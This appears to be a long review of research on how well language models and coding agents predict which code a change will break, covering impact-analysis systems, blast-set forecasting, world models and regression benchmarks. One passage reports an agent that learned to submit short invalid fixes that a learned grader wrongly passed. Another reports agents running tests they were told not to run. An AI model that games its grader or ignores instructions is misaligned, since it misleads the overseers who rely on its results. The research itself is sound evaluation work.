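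The RIPPLE system first collects every method changed in the last 100 commits that touched the seed's file. It then adds methods connected to those by calls, and all the other methods in the same classes. On average, the resulting candidates exclude 86% of a project's methods and include 77% of the right answers. Only about 6% of the candidates are right.

The second phase narrows the list. A model reads the bug report and the seed method, and writes a plan of the steps the fix will probably need. RIPPLE groups candidates linked by calls or shared classes. For each group, a model receives the plan and a short summary of every method, and picks the ones it predicts will change. RIPPLE repeats this step several times and keeps only the methods picked every time.

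On 100 commits from ALEXANDRIA, RIPPLE with OpenAI's GPT-4o had a precision of 28.2%, a recall of 36.3% and an F1 of 25.0%. The F1 is averaged over commits, so it is lower than the 32% calculated from the average precision and recall. The model greatly shortened the first phase's list, but it also discarded about half of the right answers. In 31 of the 100 commits, RIPPLE found no right answers. Without the plan, F1 fell to 17.2%.

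Keeping every method that appeared in any answer raised recall to 51.3% and cut precision to 17.5%. An engineer who worries more about overlooking a refund job than about reading extra code might prefer that setting.

Two choices in the experiment probably inflate RIPPLE's scores. Half the test commits changed more than five methods, compared with 15% of the commits Yadavally and Nguyen drew from, and RIPPLE did better on these larger commits. With the original mix of commit sizes, its F1 would be about 22%. They also used the answers to pick each seed, choosing the edited method with the most links to the other edited methods. When a search based on the bug report picked the seed instead, F1 was 19.5%.

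KatIA, the system that Stengg and colleagues tested on CONSTANTINOPLE, starts from a much shorter list, which includes only code directly linked to the seed. If the seed method a() calls b(), and c() calls a(), the list contains b() and c(). In the shop example, it would contain checkout and invoicing but not the tax report or the refund job. A model then receives the list, the seed changes and the bug report, and can remove items or add new ones.

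One version of katIA does this with a single prompt. The other uses three model calls. The first evaluates the evidence for each candidate, the second corrects the list, and the third puts it in the required format. Stengg and colleagues call these steps agents, but unlike coding agents, they cannot open the project's files or run commands.

| Method | Commits | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
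| Co-change history | 100 | 4.9% | 17.1% | 5.2% |
| Dependency tracing | 100 | 7.6% | 64.7% | 11.1% |
| ATHENA | 100 | 18.0% | 31.2% | 17.9% |
| RIPPLE with GPT-4o | 100 | 28.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| KatIA's starting list | 263 | 16.9% | 24.9% | 15.6% |
| KatIA, one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 263 | 39.9% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| KatIA, three calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 263 | 37.8% | 38.0% | 33.3% |

The katIA scores in the table ignore packages and parameter types, to make them more comparable with RIPPLE's. When Stengg and colleagues required an exact match on the full name, F1 was 22.4% with one prompt and 29.1% with three calls.

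With one prompt, the model mainly filtered the starting list, more than doubling its precision while barely changing its recall. The three-call version also raised recall, at a median cost of less than one US cent per commit. Stengg and colleagues can't say whether it did better because it divided the work or just because it made more calls. KatIA's lead over RIPPLE is also uncertain because the two systems were tested on different commits, and katIA received every seed change in a commit while RIPPLE received one.

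Scores and consistency also varied between models. With one prompt and the looser matching, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Plus had an F1 of 28.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini had 18.5%. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the same list in all three repeats for only 57 of the 263 commits, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 262.

### What the scores mean

An F1 of 33% is far better than chance. In a project with 3,346 methods where five have to change, a random list would have a precision of about 0.15%. When Yadavally and Nguyen scored RIPPLE on finding the right files instead of the right methods, its F1 rose from 25.0% to 54.6%. The file-level score may be more relevant for an agent, which can read the whole file once it has opened it.

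A perfect score isn't a realistic target, because the CONSTANTINOPLE evaluators' own labels for impacted changes overlapped by 51%. If one evaluator's labels were scored against another's, that overlap would correspond to an F1 of about 68% at best. The evaluators also had an easier task than the models, because they could see the finished commit and only had to sort its edits.

Many impact sets are small, so a single name can change a score a lot. CONSTANTINOPLE has an average of five impacted changes per commit, and some of the 40 commits in the GPT-5 study had only one or two. When there is only one right answer, a model that misses it scores zero. A median of 0% is therefore less bad than it sounds, but a developer who relied on the list would still usually have got no correct names from it.

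The most serious problem for judging anticipation is that the answer key records what developers edited, not what would have broken. If the shop's developer converts the price inside checkout and invoicing, the answer key contains only those two components. A model that correctly names all four components in the blast set has a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. If the developer forgets a component that does break, a model that names it gets a lower score for doing so.

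The answer key can also include code that the change wouldn't break. Yan and colleagues describe a commit that edited two methods in different classes. Both methods check the status code in a web server's reply, but neither calls the other, so changing one wouldn't break the other. A developer who fixes a fault in one has good reason to fix the other, and a tool that suggests this is useful, but it hasn't predicted any breakage. Yadavally and Nguyen found edits that shared a purpose in this way in about half of the commits where RIPPLE failed completely.

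Using edits is still defensible. Yan and colleagues point out that no program analysis can find every dependency, and that comparing the old and new versions as they run reveals only the differences that the chosen tests trigger. Edits at least show what a real fix involved. But a model can score low on these benchmarks and still predict failures well, or the reverse. Su and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring predictions against what breaks when simulated systems run.

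### Newer models and full agents

The models in these studies were old or small by late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. GPT-5.4 Mini is newer but is the small version of its family. None of them could search a local copy of the project or run its code. There appears to be no published test of whether a full coding agent, with any model, can take a seed change and list the other production code that must change. Stengg and colleagues name access to the full source code as a next step for katIA.

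The nearest substitute concerns tests instead of production code. Shang and colleagues took 314 commits from ten Java projects, applied only the changes to production code, and asked agents to update the tests. They then compared the tests each agent edited or added with those the developers had edited or added. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. F1 was between 45.7% and 49.4% for every combination of agent and model they ran.

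These scores are higher than katIA's, but the agents could run the tests, and the prompt encouraged them to. Average F1 was about 60% for tests that failed after the change and 36% for stale tests, which still passed but didn't properly check the new behaviour. In the jsoup commit, Codex found two of the failing tests only when it ran the full test suite, because they were in a different package from the one it had been checking.

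The agents were also bad at judging how far a change reached. When the developers had changed a single test, the agents changed 3.6 on average, and their precision was 13.6%.

This study comes closest to measuring anticipation with stale tests, because running them doesn't reveal that they need updating. On average, the agents found 42% of them. A crude search for every test that directly uses the changed code found 59%, though fewer than 2% of the tests it flagged were stale. The study again used developers' edits as the correct answers, so another developer might also have left alone some of the stale tests that the agents missed.

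## Training models to predict what a change will break

A finished commit shows what developers edited, but not what would have broken if they had stopped early. Running the changed software shows what breaks, and a computer can make a change, run the software and save the result thousands of times. A language model trained on those records can forecast the results of changes that nobody has run. Most models trained this way forecast a program's output or what an agent will see next, but Su and colleagues trained one to forecast the blast set.

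### Forecasting a program's output

*Neural Change Prediction* (Plein, Zidane and colleagues, 2026) used 44 Python functions averaging 13 lines each. A tool made small edits to them, such as swapping an arithmetic operator or deleting a condition, and ran every edited version on test inputs. The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini a function, an edit, an input and the old output, and asked for the new output.

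Before fine-tuning (further training on the records), the model was right 33.3% of the time. Afterwards, it was right 84.3% of the time on its first attempt and 87.1% within five.

When Plein and colleagues added edits that caused a crash or a timeout, accuracy rose to 95.0%. More than half of the test cases were then crashes or timeouts, and the model got 99% of those right. Crashes seem easier to predict than wrong values, such as the one the shop's switch to cents produces.

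Accuracy was higher still, between 96.8% and 99.2%, for functions with two or three edits at once. The researchers attribute this to more training data. For functions with simple inputs, they had 74,158 examples with several edits and only 2,065 with one. The test cases were also new edits to functions in the training data, so the model had already trained on many altered versions of each function.

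A model could do well on such a test by recalling the most similar example. *MLE-World* (2026), which forecasts the results of machine-learning experiments, tests this by copying the record of the most similar training program. The copied record rarely gave the right cause of failure, because a one-line difference can produce a different error. Plein and colleagues compare their fine-tuned model only with the same model before fine-tuning, and leave larger codebases to future work.

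In the shop, a model like theirs would correctly forecast that the pricing function will return 2500 instead of 25, but the user asked for that change. The forecast stops at the function's own output, so it doesn't cover the refund job.

Meta's Code World Model also predicts the intermediate steps as a program runs. *CWM* (2025) reports that the training data included more than 120 million Python functions, with a record of each function's local variables (the values it keeps while it runs) after every line. On short functions set aside for testing, the model reproduced over 96% of such records exactly.

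The records "disregard global variables and external side effects", so they miss indirect dependencies that run through either. When checkout writes an order to the database, the record would show the amount inside checkout but not the new table row that breaks the refund job.

Meta also tested whether learning to predict execution helps a model fix software. Adding execution records to the training data of a smaller version of the model raised its accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding recordings of agents at work raised that share to 22.1%.

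### Forecasting what the agent will see

Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) wanted to train coding agents without installing every project and everything it needs to run. For *SWE-World*, they trained one model to predict what a command prints, including error messages, and another to predict the test report for a finished edit. The agent can still open and change files as usual, but it receives these predictions instead of the results of running code.

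In 77.0% of cases, the larger version of the test-report model correctly predicted whether an edit would pass all the required tests. GLM-4.7, a general model without this training, was correct in 76.8%. When the researchers replaced the real output of an agent's commands with predictions, the agent solved 60.2% of tasks, compared with 68.4% with the real output.

The required tests include pass-to-pass tests, so these forecasts can cover regressions. But the researchers supply the test code and the human fix as a reference. An engineer forecasting what a new edit will break has no reference fix and may not know which tests matter.

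Errors in the forecasts can also mislead an agent that learns from them. In one run, Sun and colleagues used a test-report model that gave its verdict without reasoning first. The agent learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the model wrongly passed.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, extends this approach to seven settings, including software engineering, websites and Android phones. The forecast has the form:

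next output = f(description of the setting, everything seen so far, actions including the latest one)

Another language model rates each forecast's similarity to the real output out of 100, so the scores are not percentages of correct forecasts. On software engineering, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 68.5. Two general models, GPT-5.4 (66.3) and Claude Opus 4.8 (64.1), came close without special training.

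These forecasts, like those that Ge and colleagues train, cover only what the agent chooses to run, so even a perfect forecast can miss the damage. If the agent switches the pricing function to cents, then updates and runs the function's test, the correct forecast is that the test will pass. But the change still breaks the refund job, which may be in a repository the agent never opens. To forecast that failure, the agent would have to think of running the refund job, and by then it would already have found the dependency.

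### Forecasting the blast set

Su and colleagues ask what the change will do to the whole system, whether or not the agent looks. They describe the state of a system by its true dependency graph and by which components are working. The agent sees neither in full. It sees the extracted graph, which leaves out hidden channels and the components' code, and the results of any checks it has already run. The blast set, B, is then:

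B(s, a) = all components whose status changes when change a is made in state s

The model has to estimate this set before the change runs. In these experiments, every change passes the tests of the repository it edits, so those tests don't show what the change will break.

Studying the graph can't remove all of the uncertainty. Ten shops could have the same extracted graph and get the same pricing edit, but the edit might break the email receipt only in the two shops where the receipt includes the order total. In the other eight, the receipt uses only the order number and keeps working. A model given only the graph and the edit has the same input for all ten shops, so it has to give the same forecast for each.

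Let f be the forecast chance that the receipt breaks. If we score each forecast by its squared error, counting a break as 1 and no break as 0, the average over the ten shops is:

average error = 0.2 × (1 − f)² + 0.8 × f²

The best possible forecast is f = 0.2, which gives an average error of 0.16. Reachability, the forecast that everything with a path to the changed code breaks, sets f to 1 and has an error of 0.80. A larger model or more training data can't get below 0.16 without other information. Su and colleagues state the general result:

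expected error ≥ E[Var(B | G, a)]

Here G is the extracted graph and a is the change. The right-hand side sums, over all components, how much the blast set varies among systems that look the same to the forecaster.

The blast set varies partly because some consumers tolerate a change that breaks others. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of earlier studies, finds that this also happens outside simulations, with far fewer Java and Pharo programs breaking than are exposed to a change. The blast set also varies because of hidden channels, which are missing from the extracted graph. For example, two shops can have the same graph even if only one has a refund job that reads the orders table.

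The limit applies to any trained model that sees only the graph and the change. Such a model can still beat reachability by forecasting a probability of 0.2 where reachability forecasts 1. To get below the limit, it needs more information, such as the consumer's code or the result of a check. For example, an agent that opens the email receipt's source file can see whether the receipt uses the total.

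### Choosing which changes to run

An agent's ordinary work history is poor training data for predicting what a change will break, because it usually contains only one change from each starting point. If one change broke three services and a later one broke none, the difference may be due to changes in the system in between.

Su and colleagues instead save the state of a system, apply one change, record the damage, restore the saved state and apply the next. They ask for changes that include the one the agent prefers, a plausible alternative, a risky one and a subtly wrong one. In the shop, they could compare making the pricing function return cents with adding a separate function that does so. Both changes would start from the same state, so any difference in damage would come from the changes themselves.

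Every run takes time, so the researchers also choose which components to prioritise. One rule favours components where the graph has been wrong before. Suppose the actual blast set differed from the reachable set in six of the last eight changes to the pricing function, but in only one of eight changes to a function that formats product names. The next runs would go to the pricing function. The researchers can apply this rule without knowing in advance which changes will do damage.

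In tests on real libraries, 24.4% of the changes chosen by this rule broke something through a hidden channel, compared with 15.7% of randomly chosen changes. (Both figures count only changes that passed the edited library's own tests.)

For the synthetic systems, Su and colleagues used a related rule that also favours unfamiliar types of change and changes on which several trained models disagree. With 100 training records, a model trained on changes chosen this way had a blast-set F1 of 0.529, compared with 0.399 for one trained on random changes. But among agents trained on 360 records, those given random changes did about as well overall, so choosing carefully seems mainly to reduce the number of runs needed.

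### The reward and the break probabilities

The forecasting model starts as a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads a text description of the graph near the change and of the change itself. A short first stage teaches it the answer format. It then writes six forecasts for the same change, a program scores each against what broke, and training makes the better forecasts more likely. The reward is:

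reward = 0.2 × format score + F1(predicted blast set, actual blast set)

The full formula also has terms for classifying the outcome and describing the failure, but the researchers set those weights to zero. The reward does not account for severity, so missing the broken checkout lowers it by as much as missing the wrong tax report.

A single forecast is just a list of names. To get a break probability for each consumer, Su and colleagues sample many forecasts for the same change and count:

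break probability of a consumer = forecasts that include it / all forecasts sampled

If the refund job appears in 16 of 64 forecasts, its break probability is 0.25. Reachability gives only a yes-or-no result. With a probability, an agent can weigh the risk of a failure against the effort of preventing it.

The researchers' formula treats failures as independent, but in the shop the tax report breaks whenever invoicing does. Like the scores from Google's test-selection model, the probabilities may also differ from actual failure rates.

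On the real libraries, the average squared error of the break probabilities was 0.177, compared with 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time. Adding a round of randomly chosen training changes lowered the error to 0.143. Adding changes from the graph's weak spots lowered it only to 0.164, possibly because a training set chosen for its surprises misrepresents how often things break. However, the changes from weak spots did more to help the model rank broken consumers above working ones.

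### How accurate the forecasts are

The synthetic systems have four to seven services each. Simple rules determine what breaks, and the damage can spread one step further. The real-library evaluation counts actual test failures in libraries that were not in the training data.

| Changes tested | F1 for reachability | F1 for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic systems, all 90 changes | 0.431 | 0.571 |
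| Synthetic systems, changes with a hidden-channel failure | 0.189 | 0.304 |
| Real libraries, 137 breaking changes the graph missed | 0.137 | 0.198 |

Reachability can score above zero in the second row because the same change can break some consumers through visible links and others through hidden ones.

The 0.571 is an average of three training runs, which ranged from 0.537 to 0.611. The best of the other training recipes averaged 0.608. But the highest F1 on these 90 changes came from logistic regression, a simple statistical method, using features such as the type of change, the types of links and the number of steps between components. Because the synthetic systems follow simple rules, a model can outperform reachability on them without understanding any code.

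Real libraries are a harder test, and an F1 of 0.198 is low. A forecaster would score about that if five consumers broke and it named five but got only one right. The full set of 984 real-library records is less informative, because always predicting that nothing breaks gets a fairly high F1 on it.

The model reached 0.198 only when Su and colleagues also gave it text showing how each consumer uses the changed code. Without that text, it scored 0.142, about the same as reachability. This is consistent with the error limit, since the text contains information that isn't in the graph.

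The graph is still needed alongside the trained model because reachability does better when failures follow recorded links. On real-library breaks of this kind, reachability scored 0.675, and the model given information on how consumers use the code scored 0.575.

The model's mistakes on the synthetic systems help explain the difference. Across nine trained versions, 353 of 366 false alarms were for components with no recorded path to the change. Of the 565 broken components that the models missed, 482 also had no recorded path. By predicting failures where the graph had no path, the models found some like the refund job's, but they also raised false alarms that reachability would have avoided. Su and colleagues therefore recommend combining the models' predictions with reachability.

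The synthetic systems also make hidden channels easier to guess than they might be in practice, where a channel may leave no clue. When the researchers delete a link from the graph, they leave a weaker clue, such as a note that one repository depends on another. In the shop, a similar clue might be a configuration file that names the orders database.

The model could read at most 30 links. Adding links seen only at runtime made the graph more complete but lowered the model's F1, perhaps because they crowded out more useful ones. Raising the limit to 60 increased F1 on this fuller graph from 0.469 to 0.592.

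The forecasts also helped choose between alternative changes to the same synthetic system. Changes chosen by the model's forecasts left an average of 0.59 more services broken than the best available change would have, compared with 1.43 more for changes chosen by reachability.

### Whether training helps an agent

Su and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and used it as the agent, without a separate forecasting model. It took the two-step test described earlier, listing the consumers at risk and then choosing which to adapt.

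For comparison, the researchers trained 3-billion-parameter versions of CWM and Qwen-AgentWorld. Meta's original CWM has 32 billion parameters, and Alibaba's two Qwen-AgentWorld models have 35 billion and 397 billion, so the table compares training methods, not the companies' own models.

| Agent | Recall, synthetic | Left broken per task, synthetic | Recall, real libraries | Left broken per task, real libraries |
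|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.444 | 0.600 | 0.276 | 0.387 |
| Trained like CWM | 0.533 | 0.499 | 0.381 | 0.351 |
| Trained like Qwen-AgentWorld | 0.559 | 0.447 | 0.446 | 0.360 |
| Trained on blast sets | 0.586 | 0.363 | 0.499 | 0.309 |

Training on blast sets gave the best results on both kinds of system. The agent listed more of the affected consumers before acting and left fewer broken afterwards. But on the real libraries, it still failed to list about half of the affected consumers.

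Training like Qwen-AgentWorld, which doesn't involve forecasting blast sets, produced about four-fifths of the improvement in recall on synthetic systems and three-quarters on real libraries. Some of the improvement might come from practice at giving answers in the right form. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they would need an ordinary fine-tuning control to find out, giving the same agent a similar amount of training on other material and measuring how much its recall rose.

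Recall alone can also reward an agent for listing everything. The researchers' overall score guards against this by charging for each consumer the agent adapts as well as for each one left broken:

score = 1 − 0.25 × services left broken − 0.05 × (consumers adapted + 1)

Training on blast sets raised the average score from 0.721 to 0.773 on synthetic systems and from 0.453 to 0.613 on real libraries. If the same formula was used for both, the untrained agent adapted about eight consumers per real-library task and the trained one about five. Most of the gain on real libraries would then come from adapting fewer consumers, since the number left broken fell by only about a fifth.

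The evidence for improvement is stronger on synthetic systems. Su and colleagues trained agents on four sets of 360 records, three times each, and all twelve trained agents beat the untrained one on the same 40 tasks. However, those tasks came from only seven systems, and their confidence intervals don't cover the comparison on real libraries. In related simulations, a lightweight check of every consumer worked better than relying on forecasts.

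These experiments included no frontier models. Unlike the agents tested, a current agent could search a suspected consumer's code and read how it uses the changed function, so the error limit for graph-only forecasts wouldn't apply. But it would still have to identify the refund job as a possible consumer before checking its code.

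## How often agents break working code in a single repository

Most tests of frontier agents require only a finished edit, called a patch. They show how often an agent's patches break code that worked before, but not what the agent expected.

### Counting by test and by patch

Researchers count regressions in two main ways:

per-test rate = passing tests that a patch breaks / tests that passed before, both summed over all patches

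per-patch rate = patches that break at least one passing test / all patches

Suppose the shop has 300 passing tests, and two agents each write 100 patches for it, always starting from the same code. Each agent then has 30,000 test results. One of agent A's patches removes a file that every test needs, so all 300 tests fail, but its other 99 patches break nothing. Thirty of agent B's patches break one test each.

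| Agent | Broken test results | Per-test rate | Per-patch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 of 30,000 | 1% | 1% |
| B | 30 of 30,000 | 0.1% | 30% |

Agent A breaks tests at ten times agent B's rate, but agent B's patches are thirty times as likely to break something. The per-patch rate is the better guide to anticipation because agent A made only one mistake, however many tests it broke. Someone would also notice that kind of mistake immediately.

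The per-patch rate rises as a project adds tests, so rates from different projects aren't comparable. Flaky tests also inflate it. If each of the shop's 300 tests failed at random once in a thousand runs, about 26% of harmless patches would appear to break something.

An agent can also get a perfect regression rate by changing nothing, so the rate is informative only alongside a measure of how much work the agent completed. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) argues for measuring both.

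### Seven agents on one compiler

In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) gave seven agents 199 tasks on Scorch, a program of about 11,000 lines that turns descriptions of calculations on large grids of numbers into fast code. All but five of the tasks require adding a new feature. Scorch is well suited to testing whether agents break working code because many of its operations share code, so a small mistake there can break many of them. Most of its 160 to 280 existing tests run a calculation on random numbers and compare the answer with a trusted one. The random numbers are the same on every run, which makes the tests less likely to pass or fail by chance.

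The agents wrote their own tests for each new feature, and a task counted as passed only if all the old and new tests passed. A patch that broke an existing test therefore failed the task. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Agent | Passed the task | Broke an existing test | Failed without breaking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 16.1% | 19.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 23.6% | 17.6% |
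| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 27.1% | 30.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 36.7% | 24.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 36.2% | 28.1% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% | 44.7% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 22.1% | 45.2% | 32.7% |

Agents that pass more tasks mostly break less, but Codex is an exception. With GPT-5.4, it passed five more tasks than with GPT-5.3 but broke existing tests in 17 more. Attempts that failed without breaking anything fell by 22. Measuring only the pass rate would miss the extra damage.

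Each agent attempted each task once, so chance could account for part of that 17-patch gap. Claude's drop from 54 breaking patches to 32 is less likely to be due to chance. Patch size doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-5.4 wrote longer patches than GPT-5.3, but Opus 4.7 wrote longer ones than both and broke the least.

An agent can fail a task without breaking any existing code. For one task, Opus 4.7 wrote about 600 lines to add dropout, a technique that randomly switches off values while a model trains. All 187 existing tests still passed, and so did 52 of the 53 new tests for dropout. The remaining test failed because the new code silently converted high-precision numbers to a lower precision.

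Every task description told the agents not to run the tests, but nothing stopped them, and Opus 4.7 ran some in 33 of the 129 tasks it passed. In ordinary use, an agent would run the tests and fix much of what it had broken, so the rates probably overstate the breakage users would see and come closer to measuring how well an agent avoids breaking code without feedback. The rates also come from a single, unusually interconnected program, so they can't be assumed to be typical of all software.

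### Up to twenty rounds of edits

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used more varied code, with 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. In each task, the agent starts from an old version of a project and works toward a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead.

Two agents, usually running on the same model, share the work. The first reads the reports of failing tests and writes up to five requirements. The second edits the code to meet them, and an external system runs the tests. The cycle can repeat 20 times. Neither agent may run tests, and the second agent's prompt states that it need not think about verification.

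Chen and colleagues report the zero-regression rate, the share of tasks that an agent finishes without ever breaking a passing test. A broken test is added back to the failing tests, so the agent may repair the regression in the next round, but the regression still counts. The rate was below 25% for most of the 20 models they tested. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, got above 50%.

These figures look much worse than TensorBench's, but they cover whole tasks instead of single patches. If an agent has the same chance p of causing a regression in each round, and the rounds are independent, then:

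zero-regression rate = (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of rounds

A zero-regression rate of 25% corresponds to a per-round regression probability p of about 7% over 20 rounds, but about 24% over five. Chen and colleagues found that weaker models tended to use all their rounds, while stronger ones finished early. Some of Claude Opus's lead may therefore come from having fewer rounds in which to break something.

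The benchmark's main score hides regressions almost completely, because it depends on how many tests pass in total. While an agent is ahead of its starting point, its progress after each round is:

progress = (tests passing now − tests passing at the start) / (tests passing in the target version − tests passing at the start)

Suppose 80 tests pass at the start and 100 pass in the target version. An agent that finishes with 90 passing tests has a progress of 0.5, whether it fixed ten tests and broke none or fixed 15 and broke five.

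Chen and colleagues also report that, for most models, regressions became more frequent over the rounds, while each regression affected fewer tests. They suggest that agents solve the easy requirements early and then resort to trial and error. But the increase in frequency appeared in 12 of 20 models and the drop in affected tests in 11 of 20, which is about what chance would produce if there were no trend.

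### Models from late 2026

Both studies predate the strongest current models, and benchmarks that include newer ones tend to report breakage only as part of an overall score. One example is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The benchmark emphasizes requirements that an agent has to infer from the code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and the next model, Grok 4.7, 28.6%.

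*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the grading method, which the new version largely keeps. Open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, wrote the criteria for their own projects. The criteria cover six things, including whether the patch breaks existing code, whether it solves the problem and whether it changes only what it needs to. A patch that fails any criterion the maintainer marked as essential scores zero. Patches that break existing code and patches that don't solve the problem can both score zero, so we can't tell from the scores how often agents break working code.

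Some of the criteria concern damage that hasn't happened yet. In one task from the first version, the agent had to send every warning in a C++ program through one new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest straight to the screen. The output is the same for now, so no test of it would catch the problem. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the patch.

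*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* does separate regressions from other failures. About three in ten new failures across its ten models were regressions, but these failures occurred in long chains of requests, which a later section covers.

### Patches that pass the tests

Some patches that pass a benchmark's tests may still do damage. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks in three projects. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The models, which ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are all now old.

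Maintainers rejected many AI patches that had passed the tests. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged into the project's main code.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written. METR charts these reasons for each model but doesn't state in its text how many patches broke other code. Even an exact count would be too low, because a patch that both failed to solve the problem and broke other code would appear under only one reason.

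The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks on these old versions of the code, so when one of them wrote that a patch would break something, they were normally judging from reading it. These judgements were in effect human forecasts of the blast set, and METR didn't test their accuracy. But the patches had passed the benchmark's pass-to-pass tests, so if a maintainer was right that a patch would break something, the benchmark missed a regression.

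### Agents and people on GitHub

Benchmarks also don't show whether agents break more code than the people whose work they take over. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* using pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a project. They started with 7,191 pull requests from agents and 1,402 from people, all to Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They then kept only the kinds of work that usually alter a program's structure, which left 4,798 from agents and 1,026 from people.

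They then looked for potential breaking changes, meaning changes to the parts of a program that other code refers to, such as a function's name or inputs. Their tool rebuilds the code before and after each edit, parses both versions, and compares them against 17 patterns. It found at least one pattern in 805 of the 23,333 files that agents edited (3.45%) and in 2,733 of the 36,991 that people edited (7.40%). These totals count a file once for each commit that edits it.

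Breaking changes appeared in 11.3% of agent pull requests and 21.2% of human ones. Human pull requests edited about 36 files each, while agent ones edited about five. The human breaking changes were also more concentrated. Affected pull requests had an average of nearly 13 flagged files for people and about 1.5 for agents. A few large redesigns, like agent A's one disastrous patch, could therefore account for much of the difference in the per-file rates.

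The comparison changes with the type of work:

| Type of work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Speed improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and chores are routine upkeep. Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer at building and riskier at maintenance. Their figures only partly support this, because agents also did worse on speed improvements, which are grouped under building. The refactoring result still matters because a refactoring is supposed to leave everything else working.

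The data also include a confidence score from 1 to 10 for each agent pull request, and 99.9% of the scores were 8 or higher. The rate of potential breaking changes was 3.94% at a score of 8, 3.96% at 9 and 3.16% at 10. A reviewer who skipped the pull requests with a score of 10 would have missed more than half of the flagged files. Ferdous and colleagues don't explain what the scores measure, so the scores may not be forecasts of breakage.

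These percentages are not regression rates, because the tool flags some changes that aren't regressions and misses some that are. Suppose a developer renames the shop's pricing function and updates checkout and invoicing in the same pull request. The tool flags the rename, although everything still works. It would also flag a change to a function that nobody else uses, or a change that the project had planned and announced. But if an agent makes the pricing function return cents, the tool doesn't flag it, because the function's name and inputs stay the same.

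Two of the researchers checked 94 flagged files by hand. One confirmed 90 and the other 88, so the files the tool flags usually do contain the patterns it looks for. They didn't check for changes it missed, and nobody ran the projects to see whether anything downstream failed. People may also have a higher rate than agents because they take on deliberate redesigns while agents get smaller jobs. The study supports closer review of agents' refactoring, but it doesn't show whether agents or people break more working code.

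### When a regression means failed anticipation

Different mistakes can make the same test fail. Suppose an agent rewrites a loop that every Scorch operation shares, and the new loop skips the last number, so dozens of tests fail. The agent may have anticipated that everything depended on the loop and still written it wrong, in which case a list of dependents wouldn't have helped. In the switch to cents, by contrast, the edited function works as intended, but code that relied on the old behaviour breaks.

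An agent's own tests help to separate missed dependencies from faults in the new code. On TensorBench, Codex with GPT-5.5 produced 47 patches that broke existing tests. In 19 of those, the most of any agent, it passed every test it had written. The new feature apparently worked while something else stopped working, as one would expect if the agent had failed to anticipate a dependency. The estimate is rough, because an agent can write weak tests that miss a fault in its own code. Some of the other 28 patches may also have involved a dependency that the agent overlooked.

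A test can also fail because of an intended change, as with the shop's old test that checks for 25. SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests leave out most of these cases. TensorBench has no human solution to compare against, so if a new feature required changing old behaviour and the agent didn't update the old test, the patch would count as breaking that test.

Sometimes the agent may have suspected a problem but been unable to check. Yan and Kjolstad told their agents not to run the tests, and Chen and colleagues prohibited it, so an agent that was unsure about a consumer could only read more code or guess. A wrong guess is still a failure of prediction, but it is less worrying than never thinking of the consumer, because an agent with a doubt can resolve it once it is allowed to run a test.

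An edit that breaks nothing is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have made it without foresight. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tries to measure foresight separately from regressions. It gives 11 models a task from a real pull request, then runs hidden tests for a defect that developers fixed only in a later pull request. A model's "anticipation score" is the average share of those tests that its patches pass. The score doesn't distinguish agents that foresaw the defect from agents that avoided it by luck.

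## Changes that have to reach several repositories

A repository holds the code of one project, usually with its own tests and owners. Companies often split a product across many repositories. Suppose the shop keeps the pricing function in one repository, and checkout, invoicing and the refund job in three others that other teams own.

An agent that switches the function to cents can now see every test in the pricing repository pass, because the tests that would fail are elsewhere. The agent gets no warning from the compiler either, even if it deletes the function. In a single repository, the deletion would stop checkout from compiling at once. With separate repositories, the pricing code still compiles, and the checkout team gets the error only when it next upgrades. The switch to cents causes no compiler error even then. If pricing runs as a live service, checkout starts overcharging as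 soon as the pricing team deploys the change, even though nobody has touched checkout.

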